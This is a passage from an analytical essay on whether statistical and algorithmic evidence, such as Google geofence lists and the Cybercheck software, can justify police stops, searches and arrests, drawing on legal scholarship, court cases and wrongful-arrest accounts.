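By either test, a location record can be good evidence of where a phone was. The phone's position produced the reading, and Google would probably not have listed the phone if it had been across town. The record is much weaker evidence of guilt. A churchgoer's phone would have been on the Midlothian list no matter who robbed the credit union. The point about incentives also applies. If police could arrest everyone inside a geofence, people would have a reason to avoid banks, but the threat of arrest would do little more to deter robbery.

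Chatrie himself is a harder case, because he might never have gone near the credit union that afternoon if he had not planned to rob it. If so, his crime helped cause the record, and there would have been no record without it. By both tests, an entry on the list could be good evidence against him and poor evidence against the churchgoer, but police can't tell which kind they have until they know who committed the robbery. A workable legal rule has to depend on what officers know at the time. After the first step, they knew something that set the 19 users apart from everyone else in the county, but little that separated the 19 from one another.

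Chatrie's route gave police more reason to suspect him, because a robbery would explain why his phone left when it did. They still had to check for an innocent explanation, but they could now say why the evidence pointed to his phone rather than another.

These tests don't rule out evidence reported as a probability. An expert reports a DNA match that way, but blood from a broken window can pass both tests because the burglar left it while breaking in.

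A larger difficulty is that philosophers designed the tests for verdicts. Police have to act on less evidence than a court needs to convict someone, or they could never gather enough for a trial. A ten-minute roadside stop also harms a person less than losing a lawsuit does. The tests therefore support a rule against arresting people on statistics alone more strongly than a rule against briefly stopping them on that basis.

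### A machine that gives an address and no reasons

Some years before *Chatrie*, Kerr posed a similar puzzle in legal scholarship. He imagined a scientific study that found marijuana in 60% of Harvard's dormitory rooms, and asked whether police could search any room they liked based on that study. He used the example to argue that courts should not put a number on probable cause.

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, replaces the study with a computer model that predicts with 80% accuracy which cars carry drugs. She writes that courts consistently found statistical evidence of this kind too general for even the most permissive legal standards when people, rather than machines, produced it. She thinks machine predictions make the question pressing again because they will be more accurate than people's, and so more tempting to use.

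Brennan-Marquez's *Plausible Cause* (2017) gives the fullest defence of the courts' position. He imagines a "Contraband Detector" that finds homes with illegal weapons and is right 80% of the time. It combines more than 100 variables and displays only an address. He thinks a judge should refuse a warrant if police can point only to the machine's success rate. Police must be able to explain why the facts suggest a crime, and the judge must be able to compare that explanation with the best innocent one.

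He calls this *plausible*, as opposed to probable. Suppose that in 80% of past cases where a home used ten times the average amount of electricity, someone was making drugs there. The theory that someone is making drugs in another such home is easy to understand, but the occupant might be a keen cook or be running a computer server. Police who know only the electricity reading and how often such homes contain drugs have nothing to help them decide between these explanations for this particular home.

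Brennan-Marquez believes the Supreme Court already takes this view. He argues that the Court would have decided *Ybarra* the same way even if police had shown that 51% of the tavern's weekday customers were involved with drugs. He may be right, but the opinion doesn't go that far. The Court noted that police had not even alleged that people went there to buy drugs. In a footnote, it also left open whether a warrant could cover unnamed people if there was probable cause to believe that those present would have drugs. Strong evidence about the customers as a group might therefore have mattered.

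*Pringle* gives him more support, because the Court said that probable cause can't be reduced to percentages. But one reason it gave was that the standard "deals with probabilities". The Court has refused to name a number, which is different from holding that an accurate number could never be enough.

Ferguson, in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), points out that courts developed the rules on reasonable suspicion for officers watching strangers, which he calls "small data", but an officer with access to large databases may know a great deal about someone before seeing him do anything. Ferguson asks whether police could stop a person because of many specific facts about him, none of them criminal. The word "individualised" is ambiguous here. A flag based on one man's journeys, purchases and phone calls would be far more personal than a headcount, but the officer who receives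 it may still be unable to say why those facts suggest a crime.

Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, studies programs that learn from government data which people are likely to be involved in crime. Police traditionally establish facts and then judge whether those facts justify suspicion. Rich argues that these programs take over part of that judgment. If a program's output can't justify suspicion alone, Rich would have courts treat it as one factor in the totality of the circumstances.

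He also worries about facts that a program has no way to use. Someone whom software flags for driving at night might have a hospital badge on the dashboard. An officer at the window can take the badge into account, but a program that learned only from travel records can't. He also wouldn't let a high average probability of guilt justify searching someone who is probably innocent. Brennan-Marquez reports Rich's example of an agency that searches five people who are almost certainly guilty and five who are almost certainly innocent. The agency can't defend all ten searches by saying that it had probable cause on average.

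Rich's approach lets police use good tools, but it leaves courts to decide how much the other facts must contribute. An officer could add that the driver looked nervous, and the suspicion would still rest almost entirely on the flag. A court could guard against this by asking whether the officer's explanation would make sense to someone who had never heard of the flag.

*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), a reply to *Plausible Cause* published the same year, accepts that probable cause involves more than probability and that explanations are an important part of it. It disputes the claim that machines can't provide explanations, and argues that the imaginary Contraband Detector hides flaws in that part of the argument. The criticism is fair, because a device that by definition gives only an address is little guide to one that also lists the journeys or payments behind its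 result.

### Whether any evidence is really about one person

The main objection to this view is that all evidence is statistical. Even when an officer stops one driver for weaving, the weaving suggests drink only because of what is generally true of drivers who weave. Brennan-Marquez quotes the law professor Christopher Slobogin, who calls the distinction between individualised and generalised suspicion "meaningless". Jane Bambauer, also a law professor, argues that a finer generalisation is still a generalisation. On their account, "individualised" evidence only moves a person from a large group into a smaller one, such as from everyone whose phone was near a credit union to those whose phones left straight after the robbery.

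They are right about how evidence works, but their argument creates a difficulty for them too. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the rate of guilt differs between them. Suppose software flags a woman who drives the same motorway at 3 a.m. five nights a week. Perhaps 5% of drivers with that pattern are traffickers, but almost none of the nurses with that pattern are. If she is a nurse, she belongs to both groups, and both figures are correct. This is the *reference-class problem*. Police can't solve it by adding every known detail, because eventually the group contains only her, and they have no one else from whom to calculate a rate. A developer's report that flags are 80% accurate has the same problem, because the figure depends on the group the developer chose to measure.

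Brennan-Marquez concedes that, at some level, all evidence is statistical, but he cares whether the pieces fit together into an account of what happened. He uses United States v. Sokolow (1989), in which drug agents stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport. Sokolow had spent more than 20 hours in the air for a two-day trip to Miami. He had paid $2,100 in $20 bills, checked no luggage, seemed nervous and given a phone number that appeared to be under another name. Each fact had innocent explanations, and Sokolow turned out to share the phone with a roommate. The Court nevertheless found reasonable suspicion because smuggling explained the facts together. When Justice John Paul Stevens asked at oral argument about a traveller who had gone to Miami for the Super Bowl, the government's lawyer accepted that such an obvious explanation would make a difference.

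Brennan-Marquez identifies a real difference between a story and a count, but he doesn't show that the story is the better guide. Juries and officers can find a false account convincing, and the theory about Pringle's companions sounded sensible.

A stronger reply draws on the distinction some legal theorists make between a probability and the *confidence* it deserves, meaning whether there is enough information to rely on it. The 5% figure for the woman on the motorway could fall sharply once police learned where she worked. If they can easily find that out, they should do so before they stop her. Similarly, in *Di Re*, an informer in the car could have told the officers about the passenger.

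This reply works even if Slobogin and Bambauer are right that all evidence is statistical, since it only requires police to keep looking while they can still obtain useful facts. It helps less when police have checked everything they reasonably can and a flag is still 80% likely to be right. Someone who insists on an explanation then must be defending something besides accuracy.

Brennan-Marquez does consider other values. Race, religion or political membership might improve a program's predictions, but a judge who sees only an address would not know that police were relying on them, and so could not weigh a constitutional objection.

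### What police could do with a flag

This view implies that an AI system's flag may start an inquiry but can't by itself justify a stop, a search or an arrest. Officers would first need an explanation that the person could contest. Brennan-Marquez's conditions suggest what that involves: the facts behind the suspicion must be known, someone must be able to trace how those facts led to it, and there must be enough facts to compare guilty and innocent explanations.

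A driver can do little to rebut a trafficking score of 93 out of 100. But if police say that her car made six overnight trips between the same two cities and stopped at a different motel each time, she can show that she delivers medical supplies, or that the camera misread her number plate. An officer could also check for such explanations before stopping her.

The chance to contest a reason usually comes late. Nobody represents the driver when police apply for a warrant, and police generally make roadside stops without going to a judge. If officers find nothing, she may never go to court. Brennan-Marquez answers that the police theory must overcome the most plausible innocent account, whether or not the suspect is there to give it. To make that requirement enforceable, agencies would have to record the explanation before acting and let the person see it afterwards. Otherwise only people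 facing charges could challenge it.

The explanation must also give the actual reason for the flag. A current language model can write a fluent justification for almost any flag, even if the facts it cites had no effect on the score. Developers can test an explanation by changing those facts, for example by removing the motel stays, and checking whether the flag disappears. If the score stays the same, those facts were not the reason for it.

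Police could get round the rule more simply by stopping the driver for a minor traffic offence, which American law allows even if the officer's real motive is something else. An officer who receives a flag could follow the driver until she forgets to signal, then give that as the reason for the stop. The driver could contest whether she signalled, but she might never learn about the flag. The rule would therefore need to make police disclose any flag that led them to her.

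The rule's biggest drawback is that police would have to ignore some accurate warnings. Four of every five homes on the Contraband Detector's list contain an illegal weapon, yet officers could not search any of them on the flag alone. Simmons (2016) argues in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* that predictive programs could judge suspicion far more accurately than police now do, so officers would stop and search fewer innocent people. Rejecting such a program means accepting the extra mistakes that officers make without it.

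There can be many such mistakes. In litigation over New York's stop-and-frisk programme, a federal judge found that only 6% of stops led to an arrest. "Furtive movements" was one of the two reasons officers ticked most often, and one officer testified that it could include changing direction. Brennan-Marquez replies that such reasons were too vague to count as explanations, and notes that 36% of the forms did not identify a suspected crime. He is right that the programme also failed by his standard. But officers were already supposed to have reasons they could put into words, and the 6% figure helped show how weak those reasons were.

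## The view that measured error rates should decide

Jane Bambauer, one of the law professors who think that all evidence is statistical, argues that courts should judge a method of investigation by its results, including its effect on innocent people. Police who could show good results would not also have to explain why they suspected each person. In Kerr's puzzle about the Harvard dormitories, where 60% of the rooms contain drugs, she would let police search rooms without any evidence about the students who live there, as long as they searched only a few.

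### Hit rate and hassle

In *Hassle* (2015), Bambauer proposes two measures. The *hit rate*, or precision, is the share of stops or searches that produce evidence of a crime. The *hassle rate* is the share of innocent people whom police stop or search. She argues that judges have unknowingly kept the hassle rate low whenever they demanded individualised suspicion. Tips and officers' observations can lead police to only a few people at a time, whereas police can run software on a whole city.

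Suppose a city of 500,000 people has 30 murderers and 15,000 thieves, and police have a profile for each crime. Each profile finds every offender and is right one time in three, which is roughly where Bambauer puts probable cause. The murder profile leads police to 60 innocent people, or one in 8,300, while the theft profile leads them to 30,000, or one in 16. A judge who looked only at hit rates would treat the two profiles the same.

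The general formula is:

hassle rate = share of offenders caught × (offenders ÷ innocent people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags)

For the theft profile, that gives 1 × (15,000 ÷ 485,000) × 2, or 6.2%.

If police act on every flag, the hassle rate equals the software's false-positive rate. They can lower it by acting on only some of the flags, which Bambauer would have them choose at random. At Harvard, officers would pick ten rooms with a random number generator and use a log to prove to the judge that they had searched no others. They could expect to find no drugs in four of the ten rooms, but searching every room would disturb about 2,400 innocent students. In *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, a review of her article, Slobogin (2016) leaves open whether a judge should sign that warrant but thinks her method would help courts evaluate new techniques. Random choice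 stops officers from singling out people they dislike, though it doesn't help the students in the four rooms without drugs.

New York's police stops show how much scale matters. In 1997 and 1998, one police unit made 45,000 stops, of which 21% led to an arrest. The average New Yorker had about a 0.5% chance of being stopped by that unit over the two years. In 2010 and 2011, the stop-and-frisk programme made nearly 1.3 million stops, enough to stop about 16% of the city's residents once each. But police stopped some people repeatedly, and stopped Black and Hispanic residents more often than white ones.

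Bambauer also finds the idea of hassle in a 2011 ruling on the National Security Agency's interception of internet traffic. The agency was not supposed to collect purely domestic communications, and these made up only 0.197% of what it collected. But it was collecting nearly 12 million communications every six months, so it made about 50,000 mistakes a year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found a Fourth Amendment violation, partly because the agency had done too little to limit the damage. Having an email intercepted is not much like being stopped in the street, but the court did not accept a low error rate as an excuse for a large number of errors.

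The Midlothian geofence does well on hassle rate but poorly on hit rate. If 500,000 adults live in the area, the 18 innocent people on the list make the hassle rate 0.004%. The hit rate is at best 5.3%. Bambauer suggests that courts can accept a lower hit rate when police are investigating a single crime, because searching four or five suspects barely affects a town's hassle rate. That is a decent argument for letting police look at 19 anonymous routes, but not for letting them arrest 19 people.

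### Weighing a glance against an arrest

Slobogin's *proportionality principle* addresses that difference by requiring stronger justification for police actions that intrude more on someone. A one-in-19 chance might be enough to obtain an hour of anonymous location data but far too low to search someone's home. The principle suits staged searches well because police could need a higher hit rate at each stage.

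To apply this view, courts need a way to rank intrusions. According to Bambauer, Slobogin asked potential jurors in Gainesville, Florida, to rate 25 investigative techniques. They gave roadblocks the lowest score for intrusiveness, below government access to anonymous phone and credit-card records. Answers from one town are limited evidence, but they count against the assumption that people mind being stopped more than having their anonymous data read.

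Bambauer has made that assumption about Chatrie's case. Soon after the district court ruled against the Midlothian warrant, she defended the technique in a post titled *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)*. In a later article, *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), she points out that investigators had already pursued two innocent people by ordinary means: the ex-boyfriend of a woman who gave police a false tip, and the owner of a car like the one they suspected the robber of using. She thinks these two probably suffered more than the 18 bystanders on Google's list. That is plausible, although she acknowledges that the court's opinion does not say how police cleared the two. But she is wrong that police never learned any of the bystanders' names, since two of the three names they got from Google belonged to people other than Chatrie.

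### Searches that show police only the matches

Bambauer defines a *filtered dragnet* as a search in which a computer checks a large amount of data for people who match the details of a known crime. Police learn nothing about anyone unless the match is close enough to make that person very probably guilty, and even then they see only the relevant facts. The required probability could be 50%, 80% or 99%. A higher threshold protects more innocent people but lets more offenders escape.

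Ordinary geofence warrants don't qualify, because officers look through bystanders' data themselves. A search for phones that were in two places might qualify. In one murder case, police suspected that the killer had visited the scene the day before, so they looked for phones that had been there on both days. Apple planned similar software that would have compared users' photos with known images of child sexual abuse and alerted its staff only after ten matches. The company dropped the plan after criticism.

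All of this depends on whether the probability is accurate. If a program assigns people an 80% chance of guilt, about 80 of every 100 of them should be guilty. Many programs produce scores that look like probabilities, but no one has checked whether they are accurate in this sense.

Even Bambauer doesn't think accuracy is enough. In 1984, Justice William Brennan imagined a device that could detect cocaine in any home police drove past, and thought courts should stop it. Bambauer shares his fear, but her reason is that American criminal law covers so much minor conduct that near-perfect detection would let officials prosecute almost anyone they chose. She would therefore allow filtered dragnets only if police used them even-handedly, and arrests only for seriously wrong conduct. This would require courts to strike down many criminal laws and sentences, a plan she calls ambitious, "almost embarrassingly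 so".

### A drug dog and a pickup truck

The Supreme Court has put less weight on error rates than this view requires. In Florida v. Harris (2013), a police dog named Aldo alerted to Clayton Harris's truck during a traffic stop. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Aldo alerted to the truck again, and the officer found nothing of interest.

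Florida's highest court had required prosecutors to produce records of how often a dog's alerts in the field proved wrong. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that field records can mislead because officers rarely find out about drugs that a dog misses, and when a dog appears to be mistaken, it may have smelled drugs that are no longer there. If a genuine organisation has tested and certified a dog in controlled conditions, a court can presume that its alert gives police probable cause. The defendant may challenge the presumption, and the dog's field history may sometimes be relevant.

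A good laboratory test should not be enough reason to trust software, although *Harris* could be read to support that. If a dog alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without them, 95% of its alerts are correct when half the cars contain drugs, but only 27% are correct when one car in 50 does. Software has the same problem. Lingering smells can't explain its false alerts, although some alerts may seem false only because officers failed to find evidence against a guilty person. The more useful part of *Harris* is the defendant's right to challenge the dog's reliability. To challenge a program in the same way, a defendant would need to know how it had performed.

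Kansas v. Glover (2020) is more permissive. A deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the state had revoked the owner's driving licence, and stopped the truck because he assumed, correctly, that the owner was driving. The Court held, eight to one, that this common-sense inference gave him reasonable suspicion. He didn't need statistics, but he could not have relied on the inference if he had seen, for instance, that the driver was much younger than the owner. Justice Kagan, concurring, added that a defendant might use statistics to show that such an inference was unsound.

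A computer can easily make the deputy's inference about every car that passes a camera. Suppose a city's plate readers produced 1,000 alerts a day based on that inference, and the owner was driving 70% of the time. Police who acted on every alert would stop 300 drivers a day who were not the owner. The justices were considering a single stop, so they had no reason to ask about the total. Their reasoning also doesn't extend easily to a score based on 100 variables, because nobody has common-sense knowledge of what such a score means, and police would need data to find out.

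### Kerr's case against a number

Kerr (2011), in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, argues that numbers would make judges less accurate. Police applying for a warrant tell the judge what they found, but they usually leave out what they tried without success and never mention what they chose not to try. A judge who sees only the Harvard study may put the chance of finding drugs in a room at 60%. But if an undercover investigation had implicated half the rooms, not including this one, and 90% of the implicated rooms contained drugs, the chance for this room would be 30%. Police might also have had a reliable drug detector and decided not to use it on this room, perhaps because they expected it to find nothing.

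Kerr thinks that judges sense such gaps when the standard is vague and that a precise figure would distract them. Software makes his concern more pressing. Officers might run five programs on the same person and tell the judge only about the one that flagged him. That program's published hit rate would be accurate, but the judge would learn little about this suspect from it.

Bambauer's random selection addresses part of this, because it explains why police chose the room. It doesn't reveal the undercover investigation or the unused detector, so police would have to disclose those too. A log of every program they ran, including those that flagged nobody, would help more than a vague legal standard.

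The stronger reply is that judges' intuitions are not very reliable. Bambauer describes an experiment in which 224 judges read the same facts and estimated the chance that a search would succeed. Their estimates averaged about 55%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Kerr himself cites a survey in which 166 federal judges put probable cause anywhere from 10% to 90%. Judges also don't always spend long looking for what is missing. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of more than 33,000 warrant applications by de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, found that judges in Utah took a median of three minutes to review an application and eventually approved 98% of them. They approved one in ten within a minute of opening it.

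Those figures don't prove that the judges were careless, because police may mostly bring strong cases. Searches with warrants usually find evidence more than 80% of the time, while some kinds of warrantless search succeed as rarely as 12% of the time. Still, it is hard to believe that a judge can spot a suspicious omission in 60 seconds.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Kerr's *An Economic Understanding of Search and Seizure Law* (2016) describes search law as a way of making police take account of the burdens they impose on others, and a hassle rate measures one such burden. A court could use that rate to decide whether police may use a program at all, without turning probable cause into a percentage for each suspect.

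### Data that police produce themselves

Enforcement data can make a bad program look good. Suppose two districts have 100 drug dealers each, but police carry out four-fifths of their searches in one of them. If searches succeed equally often in both, police will find four times as many dealers in that district as in the other. A program that learns from those arrests will send officers back to the same district, and the next year's arrests will seem to confirm its choice. Comparing hit rates won't reveal the problem, because they are the same in both districts.

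Supporters of measurement can answer that police should also estimate whom they miss. Police could compare the program's flags with reports from victims, which don't depend on where officers search. They could also search some people whom the program ranked low but whom officers had other good reasons to suspect. Searching a random sample of flagged people would not be enough, because it would leave out everyone the program failed to flag.

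Police also need to define a hit before they start counting. Neither of Aldo's alerts led to a drug he could detect, yet a department could count the first as a success because the officer found something illegal. A program meant to find traffickers could have a high hit rate if police counted expired licences and unpaid fines. To test the program, its users would have to count only the crime for which it flagged someone.

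### When groups bear different shares of the errors

A program can have the same hit rate for two groups and still wrongly flag a larger share of innocent people in one of them. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, with 100 offenders in the first and 200 in the second. The software catches 90% of the offenders in each group, and half its flags in each are correct. It wrongly flags 90 innocent people in the first group (0.9%) and 180 in the second (1.8%). If the agency equalises those error rates while still catching the same share of offenders in each group, flags will be less reliable for one group.

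Bambauer suggests that equal false-positive rates would make probable cause mean the same thing for Black and white suspects. That is true only if the two groups offend at the same rate and the software catches the same share of offenders in each. Estimates of offending may also reflect where police have looked in the past. Measuring error rates can't settle which kind of equality matters more. Someone has to choose, and the measurements let the people affected see that choice and object to it. Bambauer adds that policing based on officers' own judgement already burdens poor neighbourhoods most, because police spend most of their time there. A random search of Harvard rooms would spread the burden more widely.

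### The missing figures

The most practical objection is that hardly anyone publishes error rates. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged "some uncertainty about how often the technique in fact works", citing Kerr. There is no public count of how many geofence warrants led to the right person, or of how many innocent people police questioned in the process. De Figueiredo and colleagues knew of only four empirical studies from the previous 45 years on how judges review warrants.

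The data is not especially hard to collect. Bambauer credits the law professor Max Minzner with the point that an officer who carries out a search soon learns whether the suspicion was correct. Minzner would have officers tell judges how often their earlier searches had succeeded. Bambauer thinks drink-driving cases would be a good place to start, because officers already tick boxes for signs such as slurred speech and swaying. Police could compare those boxes with blood test results and drop the signs that don't predict them.

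Police have little reason to publish figures that might embarrass them. Earlier legal obligations required New York's police department to record its stops, and those records later helped a court find its stop programme unconstitutional. The view therefore works only if a missing hit rate counts against the police, because a department could otherwise avoid scrutiny by keeping no records.

### A limit on an AI system's mistakes

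For AI, this view implies that officials may act on a flag that nobody can fully explain, if the system has performed well enough in testing. They would first have to test it on data from the place where they intended to use it, since a good result elsewhere might not hold there. They would publish its hit rate and set a limit on how many innocent people it could burden, with a stricter limit for arrests than for brief stops. If the system missed its target hit rate or exceeded the limit, they would have to stop using it.

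The trafficking software would fail immediately, because only 0.9% of the drivers it flags are guilty. Suppose its developer improves it and promises a hit rate of one in three. If police stop 20 flagged drivers and four are traffickers, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%, so they can't yet tell whether the promise was false. If they stop 200 and 40 are traffickers, the range narrows to 15% to 26%, and the software has clearly fallen short of the promised rate. By then police have stopped 160 innocent people. An agency should therefore decide before a trial how many such stops it will accept to find out whether the software works.

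A separate limit for each system would also be too generous if a police force used many systems. Ten systems that each led officers to stop a different 1% of innocent residents would together affect one in ten, even if each system stayed within its limit. The limit would have to apply to all the force's systems combined.

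## What has happened when software flagged people from location data

Agencies that look for suspects in location data have published almost none of the figures needed to set a limit on mistakes. Most of what the public knows comes from court files and news reports about individual people. In some of these cases police interpreted Google's data themselves, and in others they relied on software to interpret location data.

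### The right phone and the wrong man

Just after midnight on 14 March 2018, someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight as he arrived home in Avondale, Arizona. Security footage showed the car following him, but nobody could read its number plate. A week later, detectives drafted a geofence warrant for the places the car had passed through, and Google gave them data on four accounts. Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* describes what followed, using police records and a lawsuit by one of the account holders, 23-year-old Jorge Molina.

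A device logged into Molina's account had been in the area, and someone using the account had searched that night for "shooting in Avondale". Molina also owned a white Honda. In December 2018 officers arrested him at the warehouse where he worked and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene. An Avondale officer later said that location data, search history and other information from Google together gave them probable cause, according to FOX 10's *Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*.

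The next morning, Molina's sister called the detective and said two friends could account for his movements. They had text messages and Uber receipts. One friend had said goodbye to Molina at his home at about 12:11 a.m., and the killer fired two miles away at 12:12. Molina's stepfather, Marcos Gaeta, often drove the Honda and had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged into Molina's account.

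By noon, according to the lawsuit, the detective had texted the prosecutor that Molina was "highly unlikely" to be the killer and recommended his release. Molina stayed in jail until 19 December, six days after his arrest, and in the meantime the police named him to the press as their suspect. Prosecutors never charged him. He lost his job and his car, dropped out of college and sued for $1.5 million. In March 2019, police in California arrested Gaeta in connection with Knight's murder and an earlier one.

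If the police were right that Gaeta was the killer, the geofence correctly put the phone he carried on a list of only four. Detectives wrongly assumed that Molina was carrying the phone because the account on it was his. The white Honda seemed to confirm this, because few people own one and Molina did. But Gaeta used both the phone and the car. The car was therefore good evidence that the killer had some connection to Molina's household, but it gave almost no indication of which member he was.

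Police already had reasons to doubt the case against Molina. In October they had obtained a record showing that Gaeta had been caught driving the Honda without a licence. On another date, Google's data had placed Molina at a retirement community where his mother worked while his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town. Molina's lawyers chose these details to help their case, but it is hard to see an innocent explanation for ignoring them. The checks that cleared him took about three hours, after a nine-month investigation.

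### Three times past a burgled house

Google's data correctly placed Zachary McCoy near a burgled house, but he had nothing to do with the burglary. In March 2019 he cycled loops around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, recording the ride on a fitness app. He passed the house, which was less than a mile from his own, three times in an hour. Police thought the route suspicious and sought all the data in his Google account, including his use of Gmail and YouTube, according to the Innocence Project (2026), a group that works to free wrongly convicted people. Its brief in *Chatrie* argued against geofence warrants.

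McCoy learned of this only because Google emailed him in January 2020 to say it was about to release his data, according to The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020). His lawyer, Caleb Kenyon, went to court to block the warrant. He argued that it let police search the data of untold numbers of people to find one, according to Techdirt's *Florida PD's Reverse Warrant Leads To Innocent Man Being Targeted*. The state attorney's office withdrew the warrant after details in Kenyon's motion suggested that McCoy was not the burglar. Police still knew McCoy only as "John Doe". Kenyon met the detective anyway and showed him maps of McCoy's months of rides past the same house, according to Sophos' *Google data puts innocent man at the scene of a crime*.

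Passing a house three times in an hour is unusual for most people but was routine for McCoy. Police could have found that out by asking how often the same phone had passed the house on other days. That would have meant collecting more of his data, so a more accurate search would also have been a broader one. A company could limit the disclosure by reporting only the number of earlier passes, without the routes or the name.

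The Innocence Project describes other people whom police picked out because they were nearby. A Minnesota man became a person of interest after a geofence placed him within 170 feet of a burglary, and police records containing his name reached a local journalist. He thought he might have been on the list because he drove a cab. In Manhattan, police investigating a brawl combined Google's data with images they gave to a facial-recognition company, and targeted two people who turned out to be bystanders. A bystander can appear in both the location data and the images just by being nearby, so the two methods may have only seemed to confirm each other.

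The brief partly blames *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on computer output. In one study it cites, people reading mammograms found 68% of cancers without help, but only 52% when a computer aid failed to work properly. A review of similar research found that neither training nor instructions to check the computer's advice prevented the problem. This research comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, so it doesn't show how often detectives make such mistakes. But it suggests that having an officer review a flag before an arrest is a weak safeguard if the officer has no other evidence.

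Location searches have also led police to the right people, among them the High Country Bandits, two of the robbers in *Smith*, and Chatrie. Police later found physical evidence against Chatrie, but never against Molina. Molina's account was on the list, he had a matching car, and he had searched for information about the shooting, but officers found no gun, shell casings or motive.

### Cybercheck's missing evidence

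Cybercheck, a program from the Canadian company Global Intelligence, gives police a conclusion, while a geofence list at least gives them coordinates and times to compare with other records. An officer enters basic details of a case, and the program produces a report that places a suspect's "cyber profile" near a certain wireless network at a certain time. The profile is a collection of names, email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers.

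The company's founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that the process is fully automated and uses more than 700 algorithms. The company says police need no warrant because it uses only public information. Its prices started at $309 a case. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had made about 24,000 searches since 2017, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), which reviewed investigations from California to New York.

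Mosher also said that Cybercheck had made about 2,900 searches for suspects' locations since January 2021 and had put only one person in the wrong place, which would make it more than 99.9% accurate. Establishing that figure would require independent evidence of where each suspect had been. Police seldom have such evidence, which is a large part of why they would buy a Cybercheck report.

Several customers, however, reported problems with Cybercheck's information. An Ohio state investigator asked an email provider about an address that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect and learned that the address had never existed. In Aurora, Colorado, Cybercheck linked a homicide suspect to a named router at a house, but someone who had lived there for over 20 years had never had a router with that name. An analyst in Mississippi wrote that its information about possible suspects in a missing-child case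 was "completely false". Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation spent $30,000 on a trial of Cybercheck, submitted more than a dozen cases and decided not to sign another contract.

#### The same evening, 18 days later

The clearest test of Cybercheck came from a typing error. On 2 August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired at a family getting out of their car and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza and obtained his location records from the carrier Sprint and a geofence list from Google, but neither placed him at the scene.

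Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed Mendoza's profile near two wireless devices on the street, with "93.13 percent accuracy". His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, then noticed that a police employee had asked about 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the correct date but the same devices, time of day and accuracy score, and everything else in it was also identical.

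Global Intelligence stands by both reports and says a device may well be in the same place on another date. Mendoza may have gone back 18 days later and come within range of the same two devices at the same time of day. A simpler explanation is that the date made no difference to the result. If so, the report fails the sensitivity test that philosophers proposed for trial evidence, because police would have received it whether or not he was there on the night of the shooting. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be about 1, whatever percentage the program printed.

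Prosecutors withdrew the report two days before a hearing on its admissibility. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years. Police may therefore have suspected the right man, and a department counting convictions could record the case as a success for Cybercheck.

#### Why nobody could check the reports

Cybercheck does not keep the data behind its findings. Mosher testified that there was too much of it to store, and that a skilled investigator could reach the same results from public sources. Rob Lee, an expert at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, disagreed after reviewing some reports. He told Wired that someone would have to intercept the signal or get logs from the device or the network to learn that a device had contacted a wireless network, and neither is public.

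Malarcik said that experts who inspected the software in a separate case found a couple of hundred lines of code for searching public websites, although Mosher had testified that there were a million. In another Akron case, Mosher said a report was 98.2% accurate without showing how he calculated that figure, according to court papers cited in an NBC News investigation archived by the AI Incident Database. He testified at one hearing that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, which the university denied. He had said elsewhere that nobody had peer-reviewed it.

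#### What courts did with it

Courts treated Cybercheck inconsistently, often without deciding whether it worked. A New York judge excluded it in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. In Texas, prosecutors had a Cybercheck report that placed Sergio Cerna's profile on a wireless printer near a crime scene, with a stated accuracy of 97.25%. They dropped the report halfway through a hearing because nobody could find the printer. A jury convicted Cerna of murder without the report, after police found messages in which he had threatened the victim.

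In the Ohio case of Javion Rankin, the trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over the Cybercheck software, and they said they couldn't get it. The judge then excluded the software's report, but he had also tried to reproduce its findings himself on Google. An appeals court reversed him in September 2024 because judges may not investigate the facts on their own, and it told him to apply the ordinary rules on disclosure (FindLaw, *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin*). The prosecution won on procedural grounds, so the ruling does not amount to approval of Cybercheck.

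Adarus Black's lawyer did not challenge Cybercheck. Prosecutors had no direct evidence placing Black at a drive-by shooting, but Mosher testified that the program put Black's phone within a few feet of it, with more than 90% accuracy. The jury convicted Black, and he was sentenced to life. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that jurors later said they would not have convicted him without the Cybercheck report. An appeals court upheld the conviction. Black may be guilty, but his trial is the most worrying of these cases because a report that nobody tested in court apparently decided the verdict.

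#### The acquittal of Edward Holley

A New York case lasted until 2026. Megan McDonald's killer left her body in a field in 2003, and state police had long suspected her former boyfriend, Edward Holley, partly because they thought he had changed his story. They arrested him 20 years later, citing Cybercheck in the criminal complaint. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that messages between an investigator and Mosher showed both knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence.

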